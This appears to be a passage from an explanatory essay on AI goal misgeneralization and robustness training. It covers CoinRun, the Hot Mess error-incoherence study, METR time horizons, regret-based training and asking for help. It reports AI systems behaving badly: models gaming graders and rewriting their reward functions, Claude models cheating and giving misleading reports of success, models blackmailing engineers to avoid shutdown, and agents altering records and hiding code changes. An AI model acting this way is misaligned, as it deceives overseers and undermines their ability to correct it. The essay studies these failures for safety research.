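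The experiments are harder to carry over, because longer training can have different effects under a faulty reward and a correct one. A faulty reward reinforces each exploit the agent finds, so longer training makes the agent better at exploiting. A correct reward penalises a learned proxy whenever the proxy leads to worse results in training, so longer training could correct the goal if the training situations distinguish it from the proxy, which the original CoinRun levels never did.

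Language models that cheat on tests fall somewhere between the two. Nobody is rewarding the model during a test, so it acts on whatever it learned earlier. Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what the model o3 does when a person's instructions conflict with the preferences of the system that grades it. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader. This suggests that a faulty reward can give a model a goal that it keeps in new situations.

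*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language models were trained on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to do that. They did so in less than 1% of cases, but the behaviour persisted after both retraining and training for harmlessness. Because the series of tasks was artificial, it remains unclear whether models would do this under natural conditions.

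These unintended goals probably came from faulty rewards rather than goal misgeneralization, but the language models still pursued them competently outside training, which matters more for estimating m than how the goals arose. A more direct test would train agents of several sizes on a correct reward until they had all learned the same proxy. Researchers could then put the agents in an environment where pursuing the proxy used up something valuable, and measure how much each agent destroyed.

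## Which failures remain as models become more capable

The warning about capability robustness implies that if training removes breakdowns faster than it corrects goals, a growing share of the remaining failures should be systematic, with the system repeatedly erring in the same direction because it is pursuing the wrong goal. The rival prediction is that capable systems will keep failing mostly by accident, in ways that serve no goal.

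### The hot mess hypothesis

In the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) makes the rival prediction that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". An agent is coherent if its actions serve one consistent goal. People are intelligent, yet they pursue conflicting goals and undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein argues that the fear of a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal rests on the untested assumption that AIs become more coherent as they become more intelligent.

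He tested the idea with a small survey of researchers in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been judging the same thing. He also suggests that clever behaviour may look incoherent to people who do not understand its purpose.

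Even if AI systems become less coherent as they become more capable, they may still become more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein notes that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the agent becomes five times as effective. According to one reply to his essay, the argument assumes that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. That assumption is doubtful, since people do great harm to animals that the essay's raters would have considered more coherent than people.

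### Separating consistent errors from scattered ones

Sohl-Dickstein and others later replaced the survey with measurements of AI models. Hägele and colleagues ran models many times on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one. Variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 if the model's results vary but their average is nearly right.

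The coding tasks give the simplest version of the calculation. A model writes a program, and each test of the program either passes (1) or fails (0). If a test fails in a share w of the runs, its average result is 1 − w, which is w short of a perfect score. So for that test

Error = w,  Bias² = w²,  Variance = w(1 − w).

Here is an invented example with three tests and 30 runs:

| Test | Runs in which it fails | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
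|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| All three | | 1.6 | 1.26 | 0.34 | 21% |

If the developers fix the fault behind test A, overall error-incoherence rises from 21% to 57%, even though the model behaves exactly as before on the other two tests.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples and took three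 answers with each set.

On all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every sample, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the answers with longer reasoning were considerably more scattered. By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

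The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on question difficulty. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were as scattered or more scattered, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. The Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on MMLU, but the Llama 3 models' errors did not become more scattered with size on the hardest group.

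The results on easy questions fit the warning's prediction, since the errors that remained in the larger models were more systematic, but the results on hard questions do not. Hägele and colleagues give more weight to the hard questions because people will use more capable models for harder work. But a task that is hard for one generation of models may be easy for a later one, and the remaining errors on it could then become more consistent. A consistent error on a quiz is also weak evidence of a wrong goal, because a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time.

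### A model trained to imitate an optimizer

Another experiment by Hägele and colleagues is more relevant to the dispute about goals and skills. It used a standard optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the best value of a function. The function was shaped like a stretched bowl in four dimensions, and the target was its lowest point. They recorded the optimizer descending the bowl from 20,000 starting points and trained small networks similar to language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict its next step. They then let each network run on its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

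The average end point shows where a network is heading, and the spread of the end points shows how reliably it gets there. Larger networks did better on both measures, but bias (the error in the average) fell much faster than variance (the spread). Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Soares, by contrast, expects a powerful AI's skills to extend to new situations before the right goal does.

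However, the networks in this experiment had no opportunity to learn a plausible wrong goal. Every recorded path led towards the true lowest point, whereas in CoinRun's training levels the coin was always at the end of the level, so training fitted either goal. The smaller networks' bias also probably came from lack of skill. They followed the correct path for a while, then lost it and got stuck, which made their end points less scattered but did not mean that they had learned a different goal.

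### Averaging removes only the scattered errors

One way to make a model more reliable is to ask it the same question several times and combine its answers, which researchers call ensembling. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities that it gave to the options, in groups of up to 32 answers. With E answers in a group, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, while bias stayed the same. The total error was therefore

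Error = Bias² + Variance/E.

Suppose a model's single answers have a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.3. The total error is 0.5, and 60% of it comes from variance. If the model instead averages ten independent answers, variance falls to 0.03 and total error to 0.23. The model is more reliable, but 87% of its remaining error comes from bias, which averaging doesn't reduce.

This is a small example of the mechanism in the warning, because a method that improves reliability removed one kind of error and left systematic errors unchanged. But it supports only part of the warning, because systematic errors grew only as a share of the total, and the model was better overall.

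Taking a majority vote over a model's answers, which Hägele and colleagues did not test, can raise the absolute error rate. If a model picks the wrong answer to a two-choice question 60% of the time, the majority of 11 answers will be wrong about 75% of the time. On a question it gets wrong only 10% of the time, the same vote reduces the error rate to about 0.03%. Voting favors the model's most common answer, so if the model is usually right, voting helps on most questions but increases errors on those where its most common answer is wrong.

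Ensembling is also hard to use where misdirection is most worrying. An agent working in the real world often cannot average over several attempts because it cannot undo its actions. Hägele and colleagues expect other error-correction methods to reduce variance in a similar way.

### When the training objective is wrong

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their research summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

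They make an important exception for faulty objectives. Bias, they point out, has two sources:

Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec).

The mesa part, named after the "mesa-optimizers" in work on learned optimization, is how far the model's average behaviour departs from its training objective. The spec part is how far that objective departs from what people intended. The researchers believe the spec part was negligible in their tasks, because the objective was simply to be correct. They expect variance and the mesa part to shrink towards zero as models become more capable, so they worry that the spec part would come to dominate where developers specify the objective badly.

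For example, suppose that variance is 0.3, the mesa part is 0.4 and the spec part is 0.1. The error is 0.5² + 0.3 = 0.55, and most of it is variance. If greater capability eliminates the variance and the mesa part, the error falls to 0.1² = 0.01, and all of it comes from the faulty objective. People who issue the warning predict this pattern for reward misspecification. The total error is 55 times smaller, but the harm falls by as much only if every unit of error is equally harmful, which they deny.

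The exception does not cover goal misgeneralization, in which the training objective is right but the model learns a different goal. That belongs to the mesa part, which the researchers expect to disappear. This is reasonable where training supplies evidence against the wrong goal, but not for the original CoinRun levels, where an agent could become perfect at the training objective without learning that the coin mattered. The exception is therefore narrower than the warning, but it led the researchers to a similar recommendation, to do relatively more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

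### What the share of scattered errors leaves out

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM strongly criticizes the study for measuring incoherence as the share of error due to variance, which doesn't show how large the error is. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would count as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error comes from variance, although it hardly ever goes wrong. Such a model could still pursue a goal more effectively than any person. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

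RobertM also distinguishes bias caused by lack of ability from bias caused by a tendency to aim at something else. Only the second kind resembles a wrong goal, and the study's measure cannot separate the two. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about inferring goals from behaviour raises the same difficulty. RobertM adds that a model hiding a wrong goal would behave well whenever researchers were measuring it, so its visible errors could all be harmless mistakes.

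High variance is also an unreliable sign that a model has no goal. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, so a perfect player would look incoherent. A model that pursued a wrong goal in only three of 30 runs would also have mostly scattered errors by this measure, as test C does in the example above, yet each of those three runs could do serious damage.

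The finding about longer reasoning rests on comparing long and short answers to the same question. This controls for difficulty, but it does not show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. The scatter could then come from the question rather than from the model's reasoning becoming less coherent. The comparison also does not show how reasoning length would affect a model with a wrong goal.

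One of the researchers agreed with some of the criticism in a reply. They wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. They had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run are related. They also accepted that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and its summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

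Other readers thought the critics had dismissed too much. One commenter defended the measure by working out what each side of the alignment debate should expect. If skills generalize further than goals, a capable system with a wrong goal should usually be able to pursue it, so its failures should be consistent, like those of the CoinRun agent. If they don't, failures in new situations should vary with unimportant details. On this reasoning, scattered failures are some evidence against the warning, though the commenter called it extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. A science quiz gives a model little to pursue except the right answer, so the evidence would be stronger if the tests had used situations where a proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour.

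### Longer tasks

The models in the study are also old by the standards of the field, and newer ones can reliably complete much longer tasks. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

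If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, extending its horizon from one hour to 27 would mean reducing its chance of failing in each hour from 50% to roughly 2.5%. Uncorrected scattered errors tend to build up over a long task, so models could not have made this progress without making far fewer of them or correcting more of them. Scattered errors may still have become a larger share of all errors, if other errors fell faster.

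The exact horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has had to guess how long a person would take. The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

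Assuming the same constant failure rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would still reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. METR's horizon does not separate breakdowns from misdirection, but its results for GPT-5.6 Sol give some evidence about the split. That model's horizon was many times longer if cheating counted as success, so cheating must have made up a large part of its failures on long tasks.

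Progress is slower on work that nobody can check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Seeking apparent success

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports the most troubling failures in work that is hard to check. It draws mainly on experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large, difficult projects, often with many agents working for long periods without supervision. The models regularly left out parts of a task, played down problems and reported success. On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

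In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous operations. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they never ran the new code. In its report, the model presented keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When the author asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

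That answer shows that the model could tell a finished conversion from an unfinished one, at least when someone asked. Its failure was in not volunteering the information, rather than in lacking the skill. The same thing happened when a model built a faulty dataset and displayed a sample without comment, then identified the fault as soon as the author asked whether there were any issues.

Redwood Research calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". The author suspects that it comes from training on tasks that are hard to grade, where work that looks complete earns a good score even if it isn't. That would make it a result of reward misspecification. The essay describes a jumble of learned habits that did well in training, many of which push in the same direction. The author does not think the models have a single coherent goal or are sabotaging the work on purpose.

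This is the experience of one user, who acknowledges that their projects push models closer to their limits than typical use does. In many examples, the author could not be sure how much of the problem was lack of ability. Comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 is also difficult. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete but cheated more, which looks like misdirection replacing breakdowns. But the author began giving the models harder tasks at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, and a larger working memory may explain why it finished more tasks.

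Asking another AI to review the work helped only partly. Reviewers often believed a misleading report, and they were much more likely to miss cheating if they weren't told to look for it. The author also noticed that runs with cheating could look better to a reviewer than runs without it, while achieving less.

### Random or directed

A failure can look random or directed depending on which result researchers measure, so the same behaviour can produce the seemingly conflicting findings of the Redwood essay and the Hot Mess study. Suppose an agent has a job with ten parts, and in each run it skips one part at random and reports that it has finished everything. A test of any one part fails in 10% of runs, so by the Hot Mess measure 90% of the error is scattered. The report is false in every run, so if researchers scored its honesty, none of the error would be scattered.

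Hägele and colleagues found that many current failures are scattered when measured by whether answers are right and whether code passes its tests. The best models also scored lower on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam when they had to be right on every try, which suggests the same thing. The evidence for directed failures comes from what models do when they cannot finish a task honestly, or when nobody can easily check the result. AISI, METR and others have recorded models cheating, and their records are more systematic evidence of directed failures than one user's experience.

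Current models therefore fail in both ways, and neither body of evidence shows a model consistently pursuing a long-term goal of its own. The warning applies even without such a goal. Christiano worried more about malign failures because errors in the same direction add up, and overstated results do this even if no plan connects them. Small exaggerations in a research project all make it look more successful than it is, whereas random slips partly cancel out and some are obvious.

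The Redwood author expects greater capability and commercial pressure to remove the most noticeable failures. The essay gives a 70% chance that the specific problems it describes will be much smaller within a year, on tasks as hard for future models as the essay's tasks were for Opus, and a 45% chance that they will almost disappear. The author thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good result is. If so, the remaining failures would be increasingly directed and hard to detect, and a falling error rate on checkable tasks would give little sign of them.

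## Whether robustness training also repairs goals

Developers make AI systems more robust through methods such as training on more varied data or on the cases a system handles worst. If these methods also correct goals, systems with robust skills will seldom have a wrong goal. Their effect on goals depends largely on whether training includes situations in which pursuing the wrong goal earns a worse score.

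### Varying the training data

The usual way to make skills hold up in new situations is to train on more varied ones. CoinRun's generator already varies the layouts and obstacles, which improved the agent's skills but did not correct its goal.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a different share of the training levels for each one. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and moving it in more levels helped further. They also worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible and could only be hit by accident. Even agents that had never seen a displaced coin missed it less often than that, so the coin slightly influenced their behavior without any random placement in training.

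The repair may also have made the agents less capable. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about an early version of the experiment, includes a chart of both kinds of failure. One commenter read it as showing that displacing the coin in 2% of training levels cut goal failures to a third but made capability failures more frequent. The commenter guessed that these agents had learned to do something more complicated than run right but were not yet good at it. If so, their goal improved while their skills got worse, which is the opposite of what the warning describes.

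*Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level. But a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues needed much more variety. A mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner, and the researchers gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

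Variety also helps only along the dimensions that the developers vary. In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not rely on location, but the line was always yellow. When the researchers offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent could not have learned whether colour or shape mattered from seeing the yellow line in any number of extra positions, but it could have learned this from a few red lines that earned the reward or yellow gems that did not.

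So developers need some idea of which proxies an agent might learn, which is hard to guess. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but shape tended to matter more than colour.

### Correcting a goal with later training

Developers often discover a fault only after training an agent, and try to fix it by training the agent further. Brown and Young tested what happens to the original goal when they do. They trained 12 agents to reach a single kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each to reach a second kind, which gave 108 agents in all. They put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

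The agents did not behave erratically in these new mazes. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the chance that the agent prefers object A to object B as

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which option the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training had required such consistent preferences.

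Agents often kept valuing features of the first object after the second stage of training, even when the second object did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent that first learned to seek red crosses and then trained on red diamonds would value the diamond shape less than if the colour had also changed. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

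These were small agents in simple mazes, and the second stage gave them little reason to drop the old goal because its mazes contained only the new object, so preferring the old one never lost them reward. Later training that put both objects in the same maze and rewarded only the new one would correct the agents more strongly. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, which could eventually help developers find a lingering goal before deployment.

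### Choosing training situations by regret

Developers who do not know which proxy an agent has learned could let a program look for situations that expose it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines a method that selects training levels by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible score. For a policy π (the agent's way of acting) on a level θ, regret is

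G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward and the maximum is over every possible policy π′.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner and never finds the cheese elsewhere averages 0.99, while a perfect mouse averages 1. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may stop while the mouse still just goes to the corner. But in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, that mouse gets 0, so its regret (the gap between its reward and the best possible reward) is 1. A program that selected levels with high regret would keep choosing these, and the mouse could no longer do well by going to the corner.

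The paper proves both halves of this argument. Let α again be the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal, and let ε be how far training may fall short of the best result. If α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy in deployment. Minimax regret training instead aims for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Any agent within ε of that target also scores within ε of the best on every mix of the available levels. The result for ordinary training shows only that failure is possible, because it does not model which goals are easier for an agent to learn.

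The researchers then trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied α, the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With randomly chosen levels, agents in two of the mazes learned the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. In the third maze, 1% was enough for them to learn the right one. Selecting levels by regret usually worked at a lower α. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded below that. The strongest method, which also edited levels to make new ones and used the best possible score for each, was highly robust in all three mazes at every α above zero.

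Most developers would not know the best possible score on a level, so the ordinary version of the method estimates it from the agent's highest score so far. In the maze with keys and chests, this failed so badly that the level-editing method did worse than choosing levels at random. The levels that could expose the proxy had few chests, so the agent seldom got a high score on them by luck, and the program underestimated the agent's regret.

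Selection also cannot find situations that the generator never produces. If the generator never moved the cheese, replaying high-regret levels could not help, although editing levels did help when the edits could move it. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in unusual levels. If the reward is faulty there, selecting for high regret would concentrate training on the fault.

Even so, this is the best evidence that a robustness method can repair goals. Researchers had earlier promoted regret-based training as a way to learn faster and make skills more robust, and here it also corrected goals that random training left wrong. The paper suggests that more capable AI could search better for situations that reveal wrong goals, in which case progress in capability would help with goals. This is untested in advanced systems.

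### Adversarial training

Selecting levels by regret is one form of adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail and developers then train it to respond correctly. What this repairs depends on which failures the search finds. Training a classifier on road signs that an attacker has altered by a few pixels improves a skill. Training a language model on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals, makes the refusals more reliable, which is closer to correcting a goal. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* treats jailbreaks as a kind of distribution shift, because refusals protect people only if they also work on prompts that attackers invent later. Adversarial training can leave a hidden goal in place if the system behaves well on every input the search produces.

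### Detecting unfamiliar situations and asking for help

Plaut argues that no amount of training can settle every case. If a robot learns to make coffee on worktops that hold only mugs and ingredients, its training doesn't show whether breaking a vase on a new worktop would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut therefore proposes that agents should detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help or do something safe, such as nothing. This limits when the agent acts on its skills and goal but doesn't change either, so it is a planned version of the confusion that Mikulik thought people might prefer.

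In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a CoinRun agent that had trained with the coin at the end of the level. In 1,000 test levels with displaced coins, it could ask for the next move from an expert agent that had trained on such levels. The researchers first had it ask whenever it was unsure which action to take, and tried five measures of uncertainty. All five improved its results, but it asked mostly after reaching the wall at the end, when it had already made the mistake, and rarely when it met the coin.

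They next tried an established anomaly detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training data. They applied it to either the picture on the screen or the agent's internal representation of that picture. The detector worked better than the five uncertainty measures, but only about as well as asking the expert for help at random moments. Random requests also clearly beat the uncertainty measures, perhaps because they brought in the expert before the agent had passed the coin.

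To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Developers could not do this in practice because they do not have the future situations to train on. The program given the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent did not represent the coin. If so, a detector that relies on the agent's internal state cannot detect that the coin has moved.

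Plaut reports similar results from a follow-up study in which the expert took over for the rest of the level. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. One of the two best methods simply gave the agent a small, fixed chance of asking on every step. An agent that misses the coin keeps playing, so it becomes increasingly likely to get help. With a 0.1% chance per step, for example, an agent would have asked about 10% of the time by step 100 and about 63% of the time by step 1,000.

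Plaut points out that this works only because running past the coin does no harm. If reaching the wrong goal deleted a database, asking for help afterwards would be too late. The other leading method asked for help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. Both methods had only moderate success.

Caution has worked better for language models on a different problem. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools, and another model scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Instructions to quit whenever the model could not rule out harm raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut acknowledges that any reminder about safety might have had a similar effect. The tests measured carelessness about risks, so the results may not carry over to a model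 that confidently pursues a wrong goal, which might not quit.

The same limit applies to models' confidence in their answers. In tests of 15 language models on multiple-choice questions, more confident answers were more likely to be right, and this link was stronger in more capable models. Low confidence can reveal that a model lacks knowledge, but it doesn't reliably reveal a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, rarely asks for help when it meets the coin.

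Plaut and colleagues have also proved that an agent can learn safely by asking a mentor for help, even where some mistakes are irreparable. Over time, the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones, and that it can measure similarity perfectly. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes only a few pixels, so an agent using a crude measure would treat the level as familiar when the difference matters most.

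An agent with a wrong goal might also avoid asking. Plaut agrees, and intends the method to be part of training rather than to catch such agents after deployment. Plaut hopes to train agents to be uncertain about their objective, so that they have a reason to ask what it is.

### Teaching values and reasons to language models

With a language model, developers can train behavior more directly. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends varying the decisions in training to include ones a chatbot seldom faces, such as whether to help a user copy the model outside its developer's control. It distinguishes this from varying the details around a decision, which teaches a model to ignore irrelevant differences but doesn't train it directly on the choices that matter most.

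Training on a narrow task can affect a model's behaviour well outside it. Brown and Young cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which further training on a new objective led to unexpected and often worrying behaviour. In one of these, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly when asked unrelated questions. Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that training models to game harmless tasks could also lead to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. Training meant to make a model a more reliable programmer could therefore worsen its goals if it rewards programs only for passing their tests.

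Good conduct can also carry over to situations unlike those used in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returned to a test with fictional ethical dilemmas, in which models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. The training Anthropic settled on did not closely resemble the test. It used ethically ambiguous situations in which the user, not the AI, could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or undermining oversight.

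In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether teaching a model the reasons for behaviour changes what it learns from examples of that behaviour. Anthropic first trained models on different specifications of the values they should have, then on identical examples of preferences about cheese. On new subjects such as art and transport, each model favoured choices that fitted its own specification. The cheese examples fitted more than one value, much as the original CoinRun levels fitted both the coin and the end of the level as the goal. The earlier training determined which value the models applied, without any examples from the new subjects.

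These results show that developers can improve a model's conduct in new situations without first making it more capable, but not how far the improvement extends. Anthropic also describes a follow-up that looked for failures in other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. The perfect scores on blackmail had therefore not carried over to every setting where an agent could do harm. *Broadening the training set for alignment* warns that if developers train a model to seek power and then briefly train it to call itself a harmless assistant, a model that reasons about its own goals may eventually conclude that this description is false.

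### The dispute over which generalizes further

Soares expects capabilities to generalize further than alignment, but the AI researchers Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope disagree. They argue that understanding human values comes with general competence. Human writing is full of judgments about what people want and what they find wrong, so a model that learns to predict it must learn a great deal about values. Millidge adds that judging an outcome is usually easier than achieving it. For example, most people who can tell that a bridge has collapsed couldn't build one. A system might therefore know what people want in a new situation well before it could achieve it.

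Pope also rejects the analogy with human evolution. He attributes people's sudden gain in ability to culture, which let each generation pass on what it had learned, and says natural selection had shaped their goals only indirectly. Developers train an AI's behaviour directly throughout, so he sees little reason to expect a similar sudden divergence between its abilities and its goals.

The experiments do not support a general rule in either direction. In CoinRun, the agent's skills carried over to the new levels and its goal did not, as Soares would expect. But the agent had almost no knowledge of the world, and its training contained no evidence that the coin mattered. A language model starts with far more knowledge of what people want. Anthropic's cheese experiment shows that values can carry over to distant subjects, and the study of insecure code shows that bad conduct can too. *Broadening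 the training set for alignment* suggests that alignment generalizes further under some circumstances than others, since some people apply their principles to new situations as soon as they understand them and others do not.

### Knowing the goal and pursuing it

Millidge and Pope's argument is more convincing about what a capable system knows than about how it will use that knowledge, which is what the warning concerns. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's wishes very well and use them to cheat the victim.

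Even the small CoinRun agent had two parts that learned different wrong goals. The actor chose the agent's moves, and the critic estimated how much reward to expect and helped to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, and that showing it a coin made no discernible difference. But in the test with the permeable wall, the actor left the place that the critic rated highest. Langosco and colleagues infer that an agent could pursue a wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

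Some current language models also have knowledge that they do not use. The model that had not converted a program, for example, admitted this only when the Redwood Research author asked. Teaching it more about programming, or about what users want from a report, would not obviously have made it volunteer the truth.

Developers can still use a model's knowledge by having it judge the conduct of other models or invent situations that would reveal a proxy goal. But they first need to know whether the model is reporting what is true or what a person would say. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an agent that learns to say whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code works or what a human engineer would say about it. The two predictions are identical throughout training and differ only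 on code that the engineer would misjudge, where people would most need the agent's help.

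## How to judge robustness research as safety work

A method that makes an AI system's skills more robust may correct the system's goal, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Researchers and funders usually have to choose among such methods before anyone knows how they will affect advanced systems, so they need a way to decide which robustness research counts as safety work.

### The safety-capabilities balance

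Hendrycks and Mazeika propose counting a method as a contribution to safety if it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. To test this, researchers measure how much the method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy on inputs designed to mislead the system, and how it affects general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning about typical problems. They can use rewards in Atari video games or accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection as proxies for general capabilities.

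The second measurement detects what Hendrycks and Mazeika call capabilities externalities, increases in general ability that are a side effect of safety research and can help or harm safety. Because many other people already work on general capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to make systems safer than they would have become anyway. They suggest that more cautious researchers keep these externalities close to zero.

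A simple formula, not taken from their paper, can express the idea. Suppose that among ordinary models each extra point of capability tends to come with β extra points on the safety metric. If a method raises the safety score by ΔS and capability by ΔC, the safety gain beyond what capability alone would have brought is

D = ΔS − βΔC.

If β is 0.8, a method that adds 4 points of safety has a D of 4 when it adds no capability, but a D of zero when it also adds 5 points of capability. In the second case, any other method that added 5 points of capability would have added as much safety.

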